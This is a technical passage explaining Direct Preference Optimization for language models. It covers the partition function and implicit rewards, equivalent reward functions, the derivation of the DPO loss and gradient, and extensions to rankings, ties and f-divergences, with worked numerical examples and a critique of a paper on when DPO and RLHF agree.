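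The method in that paper avoids estimating the partition function by changing the reward. This function depends on the responses only through the distribution of their rewards under the reference policy. If each reward is replaced by its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher, this distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt (ignoring ties). The partition function is then $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. However, quantiles discard the sizes of the gaps between the original rewards, so the optimal policy for the new reward is generally different.

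### From a policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi_r$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this closed-form link between rewards and optimal policies as the key idea of DPO. The first term is the implicit reward, which can be computed with only one pass through each of two networks. The second term contains the sum that nobody can compute, but its value is the same for all responses to a prompt.

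| Response | True reward | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.027 | −1.306 |
| B | 1 | −0.027 | −0.306 |
| C | 2 | 0.973 | 0.694 |

Adding $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.027 for the middle column and 1.306 for the last, recovers the true rewards.

Papers define the implicit reward slightly differently. *Reward Auditor* (2025) includes the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds an arbitrary offset that depends on the prompt. In this report, the implicit reward is the log-ratio term alone.

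The calculation so far started from a reward, but it can also start from any policy $\pi$ that gives every response a positive probability. If the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the weight of each response is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\pi$. These weights already add up to one, so the optimal policy is $\pi$ itself. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a policy as the optimiser for the reward that it induces. In the example, the policy that swaps A and C is optimal at $\beta=1$ for rewards of $-0.916$, 0 and 0.916. The gaps of 0.916 between these rewards are close to the true gaps of 1, which is why the policy came so near the optimum.

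### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$$

The function $f$ can take a different value for each prompt. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 10, 11 and 12, but not to 0, 2 and 4. Two lemmas describe what equivalent rewards have in common.

**Lemma 1: equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities.** The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels. The lemma also holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses. It fills each place in the ranking by choosing from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by $e^{f(x)}$, which leaves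 the probability unchanged.

**Lemma 2 (equivalent rewards give the same optimal policy).** Adding $f(x)$ to every reward adds $f(x)$ to the objective of every policy, because the policy's probabilities add up to one, so the best policy doesn't change. In the closed form, the shift multiplies each weight and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so it cancels. If the rewards in the example become 5, 6 and 7 with $\beta=1$, the partition function rises from 2.793 to 414.6, but the policy is still 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

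Lemma 1 describes the ambiguity already seen in the Bradley–Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces it to the training of the reward model, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Lemma 2 shows that the shift in reward that comparisons cannot determine has no effect on the policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that in a one-step problem, this shift is all that remains of potential-based shaping, a technique for altering rewards in longer decision problems.

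The converses of both lemmas also hold. If two reward functions share an optimal policy for the same $\beta$ and reference policy, the inverted formula shows that they differ by $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z'(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. If two reward functions give the same Bradley–Terry probability for every pair of responses, they also give the same reward differences, because the logistic function is one-to-one. Knowing all the preference probabilities would therefore determine one class of equivalent rewards, and each class has exactly one optimal policy.

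A shift in the reward can still affect training. In the formula of Peng and colleagues, the baseline $V(s)$ depends only on the state, so by Lemma 2 it does not change the optimal policy. Yet their experiments showed that the baseline was crucial, because when they fit a network to the policy, they weight actions by the exponential but do not divide by $Z(s)$. Without the baseline, states with high returns would dominate the fit.

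Rafailov and colleagues similarly point out that leaving out the normalising term in RLHF does not change the optimum but can make the gradient noisy and training unstable. Earlier RLHF work subtracted the score of a human-written response, which they regard as a single-sample estimate of that term.

### Which reward DPO selects

A DPO-trained model can express only rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, whereas a separate reward model can output any number for any response. Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that this restriction excludes nothing important, because every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of this form if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$ for all prompts and responses and $\beta>0$.

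The proof takes an arbitrary reward $r$ from the class and subtracts its best attainable value for each prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so $r'$ is equivalent to $r$. The second equality is the inverted formula, so $r'$ has the required form.

Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta\log(\pi'/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ are equivalent, so they differ by some $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Summing over all responses gives $1=e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so $f(x)=0$ and the two rewards are identical.

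The selected reward is the one whose partition function equals 1 for every prompt, so the best attainable value of the KL-regularised objective is zero. In the example at $\beta=1$, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12 both become $-1.027$, $-0.027$ and $0.973$. DPO needs no separate convention to fix the additive constant, because a language model's probabilities sum to one by construction.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that a particular network can represent it or that training on a finite set of comparisons will find it.

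### What the implicit reward can rank

For a single prompt, the implicit reward ranks the responses in the same order as the underlying reward, with the same differences between them. *Reward Auditor* relies on this when it treats DPO-trained models as reward models and ignores $Z(x)$ in comparing responses to one prompt. Where the reference model is unavailable, the paper sets $\pi_{\text{ref}}=1$, which leaves only the policy's log-probability. This is riskier than ignoring $Z(x)$, because the missing reference term varies from response to response. At $\beta=10$, the optimal policy in the example returns A with probability 0.465 and C with probability 0.227. The log-probability therefore ranks A first, although the implicit reward is higher for C ($1.27$) than for A ($-0.73$).

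The preference data also don't determine the probability of a response that never appears in them. Suppose the annotators compare only A and B, and choose B 73.1% of the time. At $\beta=1$, any policy that returns B about 1.63 times as often as A fits these choices perfectly. Both (0.304, 0.496, 0.200) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) do so, but they give C very different implicit rewards. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO has too little information to learn well-calibrated probabilities because its loss does not depend on $Z(x)$. The paper proposes encouraging the model to keep the total probability of A and B constant, which favours the first policy. That is a cautious choice when nothing is known about C, although the true optimum in this example returns C 52.9% of the time.

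Levels of implicit reward are not comparable across prompts, even if the policy is exactly optimal. Suppose the responses to a second prompt also have rewards 0, 1 and 2, but the reference policy returns the best response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. At $\beta=1$ the best response has an implicit reward of 0.015, compared with 0.973 for an equally good response to the first prompt. The implicit reward is measured relative to the best value attainable for the same prompt, and the reference policy leaves little room for improvement on the second prompt.

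A developer who used these scores to pick the best answers from a mixed dataset would therefore favour prompts on which the reference policy does badly. A separate reward model does not necessarily solve this problem. If it is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, Lemma 1 applies to it too, and the relative levels of its scores on different prompts depend on how the network happens to generalise. Setting these levels from data would require other information, such as ratings on a common scale.

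## How the partition function cancels and gives the DPO loss

The inverted formula expresses a reward as the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, a term that nobody can compute for a real language model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels.

### The substitution

Let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for a reward $r$, and write $\hat r(x,y)$ for its implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Putting the inverted formula into the Bradley–Terry model gives

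$$\begin{aligned}
p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)&=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\\[4pt]
&=\sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_1)+\beta\log Z(x)\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y_2)+\beta\log Z(x)\big]\Big)\\[4pt]
&=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Both brackets in the second line contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. Computing the third line requires only the probabilities that two language models assign to two known responses.

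Lambert shows the same step in *Lecture 6* of his course using the exponential form of the model, where every term in the numerator and denominator carries the factor $Z(x)^\beta$. In the example with A, B and C at $\beta=1$, the exponentials of the true rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and those of the implicit rewards are 0.358, 0.973 and 2.646. Each true-reward value is 2.793 times the matching implicit-reward value, so the ratios between responses are the same for both rewards.

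The differences between implicit rewards should then equal the differences between true rewards. With implicit rewards of $-1.027$, $-0.027$ and $0.973$, they do:

| Comparison | Difference in implicit reward | True difference | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.027 + 1.027 = 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| C over B | 0.973 + 0.027 = 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| C over A | 0.973 + 1.027 = 2 | 2 | 0.881 |

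### From the identity to a training loss

The calculation so far started from a reward and its optimal policy, but in training only the labels are known. Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the last line of the substitution gives a preference probability for every pair of responses under any such policy. DPO training searches for the policy that makes the annotators' choices most probable.

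Write $\pi_\theta$ for the language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for its implicit reward. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the same loss that two-stage RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with the implicit reward replacing the output of a separate network.

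Computing the loss for a pair requires the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference policy. Suppose the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of $-42$ and the other $-45$, while the reference policy gives them $-43$ and $-44.5$. The preferred response's log-probability is higher by 3 under the policy and by 1.5 under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.1$, the difference in implicit reward is $0.1\times(3-1.5)=0.15$, and the loss is 0.621. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

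The example shows where the loss has its minimum. Suppose annotators compare each of the three pairs equally often and choose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. At $\beta=1$, the average losses are as follows.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Implicit gaps: B−A, C−B, C−A | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.693 |
| Swapped (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.92, 0.92, 1.83 | 0.511 |
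| Optimal for β = 1 (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1, 1, 2 | 0.510 |
| Optimal for β = 0.5 (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | 2, 2, 4 | 0.608 |

The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective also has the lowest loss. That loss is well above zero because the annotators disagree, so no policy can predict every label. The last policy favours C too strongly, so its loss is high on the labels where C lost.

### The gradient and its weight

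Let $u=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $1-\sigma(u)$, which equals $\sigma(-u)$. The reference policy is fixed, so its log-probabilities have no gradient, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

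(An appendix of the DPO paper prints the weight with the two responses interchanged; the main text has it right.)

The second bracket is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other response. The weight is the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit reward, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little influence.

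Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy. Every implicit reward is then zero, every pair has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$, and every weight is one half. This holds for any $\beta$ and any reference policy.

In the example, we can store the policy as three adjustable scores whose exponentials are proportional to the probabilities. For a label of C over A, the gradient changes only the scores of C and A, by equal amounts in opposite directions. With $\beta=1$ and a step size of 1, one update raises the score of C by 0.5 and lowers that of A by 0.5. The probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353. The implicit gap between C and A becomes 1, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.313. The weight falls to 0.269, so a second identical label would move the scores about half as far.

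The policy stops moving because the labels disagree. At the optimal policy, the gap between C and A is 2, so a label that prefers C has a weight of 0.119 and one that prefers A has a weight of 0.881. Since 88.1% of the labels prefer C and 11.9% prefer A, the two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel, and the average gradient is zero.

The weight also matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other without such a weight. On summarisation, the model trained with unlikelihood repeated the word "when" over and over. They left this baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless.

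### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO removes the separate reward network, the reinforcement-learning loop and the value model that PPO needs. It trains on responses already in the dataset instead of generating new ones, so the gradient passes directly through the log-probabilities.

The DPO loss keeps the reward, expressed through the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy, so computing it still requires the reference policy's log-probabilities. Since the dataset is fixed, a developer can compute these once and then unload the reference model, leaving a single network in memory during training.

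Somebody still has to generate and label the responses beforehand. Developers often use a public dataset, and the supervised model that wrote its responses may be unavailable as a reference policy. If so, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses alone and use it as the reference policy, to bring it closer to the model that wrote the responses.

DPO also gives less control over how far the policy ends up from the reference policy. Lambert notes that the dataset and $\beta$ together determine this distance, whereas some reinforcement-learning systems adjust the KL penalty during training. He also recalls that the paper appeared in May 2023, but people did not find data and settings with which DPO worked well until about that autumn.

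### Two prompts, and single ratings

The cancellation needs two rewards that contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and a model of the data that depends only on their difference. A comparison between responses to different prompts fails the first requirement. The difference in reward is then

$$r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)=\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)+\beta\log Z(x_1)-\beta\log Z(x_2)$$

The second prompt from the previous section also has responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the reference policy already returns the best one 98% of the time. At $\beta=1$, $\log Z$ is 1.027 for the first prompt and 1.985 for the second. The best responses to the two prompts are equally good, so each should win half the time when they are compared. But their implicit rewards are 0.973 and 0.015, so someone who ignored the partition functions would predict that the first wins 72% of the time. Adding the missing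 term, $1.027-1.985=-0.958$, makes the difference in rewards zero.

With only a single rated response, $Z(x)$ does not cancel. Suppose an annotator gives C its true reward of 2, and a developer tries to train the policy until the implicit reward of C is also 2. At $\beta=1$ this requires $\pi(C)=0.2\,e^{2}\approx 1.478$, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The correct target is $2-\log Z(x)\approx 0.973$, and computing $Z(x)$ requires the rewards of the other responses.

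*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* makes the term computable by replacing rewards with quantiles. When ties are rare, the sum over all responses becomes the integral of $e^{q/\beta}$ over quantiles $q$ from 0 to 1, which is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. At $\beta=1$, $Z\approx 1.718$ and $\beta\log Z\approx 0.541$ for every prompt. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's responses should therefore have an implicit reward of $0.9-0.541=0.359$, so training should make it about 1.43 times as likely as under the reference policy. The method trains the policy by regression to minimise the squared gap between the implicit reward and this target. To estimate the quantile, a developer scores a sample of responses from the reference policy and finds the fraction that score no higher. This is much easier than estimating $Z(x)$ under the original reward.

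The assumption about ties matters in the example with A, B and C, whose quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Half of the reference policy's draws are the same response, so the true partition function at $\beta=1$ is 2.036 instead of 1.718. Long free-form answers come much closer to meeting the assumption than a choice among three options does.

Ratings cause no difficulty if each prompt has two rated responses. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use the rating gap, the amount by which the rating of the preferred response exceeds that of the other. One of their losses adds to the DPO loss a penalty proportional to

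$$\Big(\text{rating gap}-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

The partition function cancels in the square bracket as it does in DPO. If C is rated 2 and A is rated 0, the penalty is zero at the optimal policy, whose implicit gap is also 2.

Rating gaps can help a great deal in theory. Known guarantees for learning from comparisons alone contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Viano and colleagues prove guarantees without this factor when the rating gaps are accurate. These guarantees are upper bounds, so they do not show that DPO does exponentially worse.

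### Rankings and ties

Annotators sometimes rank several responses instead of comparing two, and the Plackett–Luce model then takes the place of Bradley–Terry. Let $y_{(1)},\dots,y_{(K)}$ be the responses from best to worst. Substituting the inverted formula multiplies every exponential by the same $Z(x)^\beta$, which cancels at each place in the ranking:

$$p\big(y_{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y_{(K)}\mid x\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp\hat r\big(x,y_{(k)}\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\hat r\big(x,y_{(j)}\big)}$$

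The sum in each denominator covers only the responses not yet ranked, at most $K$ of them. In the example, the ranking C, B, A has probability $0.665\times 0.731\times 1=0.486$ under both the true and the implicit rewards. The negative logarithm of this product is the DPO loss for rankings, which is the ordinary DPO loss when there are two responses. For three responses, it starts at $\log 6\approx 1.79$ because the implicit rewards are initially zero, which makes all six orders equally likely.

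An annotator may also find two responses equally good, which the Bradley–Terry model does not allow for. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace it with two older models that give ties a probability. They point out that the expression for the difference in reward comes from the KL-regularised objective alone, so it can be used with other preference models.

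For a difference in reward $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$, the Rao–Kupper model gives $y_1$ a probability of winning equal to $\sigma(d-\alpha)$. The threshold $\alpha$ stands for the smallest difference that a judge can perceive. The second response wins with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

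$$p(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}},\qquad p(\text{tie})=2\nu e^{-d/2}\,p(\text{win})$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set the parameters so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means $\alpha=\log 3$ and $\nu=1$. C and B, which differ in reward by 1, then have these probabilities:

| Model | C wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | – | 0.269 |
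| Rao–Kupper | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 |
| Davidson | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |

Both models depend on the rewards only through their difference $d$, so $Z(x)$ cancels. It would not cancel if annotators called a tie whenever both responses fell below some absolute standard, because adding a constant to both rewards could then turn a tie into a win.

The choice of preference model affects results when the data contain close pairs. In Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, a language model with about 7 billion parameters wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made translations worse and kept the policy nearer to the reference policy. The same happened in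 summarisation. The tied pairs did not cause this harm with the losses that model ties explicitly.

A formula that they use to explain the pull towards the reference policy also describes what DPO aims for in general. If annotators prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$, the ideal DPO policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

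For a tied pair, $p$ is one half and the last factor is 1. The policy should then keep the ratio it started with.

### Penalties other than the KL divergence

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family of penalties, the $f$-divergences. Each uses a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ to measure how far the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ departs from 1:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

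The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence used so far. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extежds DPO to other members of the family, in a method called f-DPO.

To see why the method extends, maximise the expected reward minus $\beta D_f$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. For every response with positive probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

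$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\lambda(x)$$

Each prompt has one constraint, so the multiplier depends only on the prompt and cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The loss has the same form as before, with $\beta f'$ of the ratio in place of the implicit reward. For the KL divergence, $f'(t)=\log t+1$ and $\lambda(x)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta$, which gives the familiar formula.

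The formula applies only while probabilities stay positive. For the $\chi^2$ penalty, $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$ and $f'(t)=t-1$. At $\beta=1$, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46. The values of $f'$ are $-0.7$, $0.3$ and $1.3$, and their consecutive differences equal the true reward gaps of 1.

At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy is (0, 0.36, 0.64), so it never returns A, and the values of $\beta f'$ are $-0.5$, $0.1$ and $1.1$. The gap between C and B is still 1, but the gap between B and A has shrunk to 0.6, so the loss would assign B a 65% chance of beating A when the true figure is 73%. Any reward for A up to 0.4 would produce the same policy. When a response has zero probability, the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative adds a multiplier for that response, which does not cancel.

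Under the KL divergence, the slope $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, so every optimal probability stays above zero if rewards are finite. Viano and colleagues remark that variants of one of their rating-based losses could use other $f$-divergences, such as $\chi^2$. That substitution is safe only if $\beta$ is large enough to keep the relevant probabilities positive.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

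None of the conditions so far requires the reference policy to be good. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (ICML 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that one more condition is necessary. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data, the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

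That policy does not always do so. Dividing the closed form for one response by the closed form for the other, and taking logarithms, gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, the first term on the right is negative enough to outweigh the second, and the RLHF optimum still returns the worse response more often than the better one. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF differ in this case, and DPO optimises an advantage over the reference policy instead of agreement with human preferences.

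Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by 1, and $\beta=1$. The reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9. The log-ratio under the reference policy is $\log(1/9)\approx-2.197$, and the reward difference adds only 1, so the case violates the condition. Under the RLHF optimum, the better response has odds of $(0.1/0.9)\times e\approx 0.302$, or a probability of 0.232.

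For DPO, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the better response 73.1% of the time and the worse one 26.9% of the time. If $u$ is the implicit reward of the better response minus that of the worse, the expected loss is

$$L(u)=-0.731\log\sigma(u)-0.269\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(u)-0.731$, which is zero at $u=1$. The log-ratio of the DPO policy is therefore $-2.197+1=-1.197$, and its probability for the better response is 0.232. Chen and colleagues' formula gives the same number, since the odds $0.731/0.269$ equal $e$. The two methods therefore agree exactly in this case, although the theorem implies that they disagree.

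Yang and colleagues make an error in their proof that the RLHF optimum does not minimise the DPO loss when the condition fails. They shift a little probability from the dispreferred response to the preferred one and calculate that the loss falls, but they count only labels in which the better response won. In the test case, moving the gap from 1 to 2 reduces the loss on those labels from 0.313 to 0.127, but raises it from 1.313 to 2.127 on labels in which the worse response won. The average over both kinds rises from 0.582 to 0.665, so the shift makes the policy worse.

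This step of the proof also does not use the violated condition. With reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the condition holds, and the numbers in the calculation are the same. The argument would then show that the RLHF optimum never minimises the DPO loss, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

The problem comes from assuming that the winner of every labelled pair has the higher true reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the paper also relies on, the worse response sometimes wins. If a dataset contains both outcomes for the same two responses, no policy can satisfy the condition for every pair, because each response would have to be more probable than the other.

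Yang and colleagues accept in one appendix that the algebraic substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. In another, they note that RLHF also ends up preferring the worse response in these cases. They still maintain that DPO's optimum differs from RLHF's and that the gap grows without limit, but the two optima are the same for the expected loss under Bradley–Terry labels.

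The gap does grow without limit if the better response wins in every label in the dataset, because no label then pushes the gap back down. This can easily happen when each pair receives only one label. The gap grows this way whether or not the reference policy favours the worse response, and a freely adjustable reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same problem. The cause is that the labels never disagree, which the next section discusses.

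Yang and colleagues also argue that a policy can get stuck in what they call the undesirable solution space, where it favours the preferred response more than the reference policy does but still returns the other response more often. They are right that the gradient weight on a correctly ordered pair shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference policy. In the test case, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.269 at the optimum, and it would be 0.1 if the two responses became equally likely.

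However, the RLHF optimum in this example lies inside that space, since $-1.197$ is between $-2.197$ and 0, so a policy that left it would have overshot the optimum. Until the policy reaches the optimum, the weight never drops below $\sigma(-\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward, however poor the reference policy is. The weak gradient hinders a developer who wants the better response to become the more probable one, but that is a different goal from maximising the KL-regularised objective.

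**Alignment relative to the reference policy.** That different goal is reasonable, and the paper's warning applies to it. A DPO policy can rank a pair correctly by implicit reward and still return the worse response most of the time (77% in the test case). A developer who watches only the loss, or the share of pairs with correctly ordered implicit rewards, will not notice this. Two-stage RLHF has the same weakness, because its objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, even when the reference is bad. One remedy is to reduce $\beta$. At $\beta=0.25$, both methods give the better response a probability of 0.858.

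Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5% of the preference pairs they examined, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and $\beta=0.1$. The log-ratio of the two responses under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the correction from the reward averaged only 0.20. That correction implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which would make most choices nearly 50–50 under the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Even a difference fifty times larger would add only 10 to the log-ratio, and the condition would still often fail. Much of the spread in the log-ratio probably comes from length and wording, since each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response.

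As a remedy, they propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards the policy for making preferred responses more probable than dispreferred ones. The multiplier that depends only on the prompt again cancels between two responses, but the new term leaves the reciprocals of their probabilities under the optimal policy, which are unknown. CPO uses the reference policy's probabilities instead, and its loss subtracts the resulting margin from the difference in implicit reward. By design, CPO targets a different policy from the one that maximises the KL-regularised objective.

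One experiment used reference policies that had been deliberately damaged by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. Models were then trained on the rest with DPO or CPO. GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, with a correction for length. DPO's win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. These results support using a margin when the reference policy is poor. They do not test the claimed gap between DPO and RLHF, because the experiment included no RLHF model trained from the same damaged reference policies.

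Another comparison casts doubt on their explanation for CPO's advantage. They trained a version of DPO that removes the supposed fault by treating the reference policy's log-ratio as zero whenever it favours the dispreferred response. With an undamaged reference policy, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO, so most of the difference between the two must come from something other than the sign of the reference policy's preference.

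## The Bradley–Terry assumption

So far, the annotators in the examples have chosen exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The DPO loss relies on this assumption, although the closed form for the optimal policy does not. Annotators can rank responses consistently and still violate the assumption.

### Additive log-odds

Write the log-odds of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$\ell(y_1,y_2)=\log\frac{p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{p(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)}$$

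Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. The log-odds must therefore add up: $\ell(y_1,y_2)+\ell(y_2,y_3)=\ell(y_1,y_3)$ for any three responses to a prompt.

In the running example, C beats B and B beats A with probability 0.731 each, which means log-odds of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C must then beat A with log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.881. Suppose annotators choose C over A only 60% of the time. The ranking is still consistent, with C first and A last, but the log-odds for C over A are $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$ instead of 2, so no set of rewards can reproduce all three probabilities. This could happen if B shares most of its text with each of the others, making the differences easy to spot, while A and C have little text in common.

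DPO then fits the preferences only approximately. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss brings the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data.

| Comparison | True probability | Fit, pairs equally common | Fit, 80% of comparisons are C against A |
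|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.562 |
| C over B | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.562 |
| C over A | 0.600 | 0.717 | 0.621 |

Both fits get all three probabilities wrong. At $\beta=1$, the first fit gives a policy that returns C with probability 0.341, compared with 0.529 when the log-odds are additive. The two fits also differ, so the choice of pairs to compare affects the policy even with unlimited labels. If the Bradley–Terry model held, both datasets would lead to the same rewards.

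Pukdee and colleagues also describe how to make the model hold by design, by drawing the winner and the loser independently for each prompt, from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$ respectively. For a given pair, the probability that $y$ is the winner is then proportional to $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, and the probability that $y'$ is the winner is proportional to $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$, where a response's score is $\log(p_+/p_-)$ evaluated at that response. A developer can do this by having a strong model write every "preferred" response and a weak model write every other one. However, the reward then measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write a response, not anyone's judgement of it.

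### Triangle-curl

How much does a failure of additivity cost? Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, answer with a quantity that they call triangle-curl. For three responses, the curl is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle:

$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=\ell(y_1,y_2)+\ell(y_2,y_3)+\ell(y_3,y_1)$$

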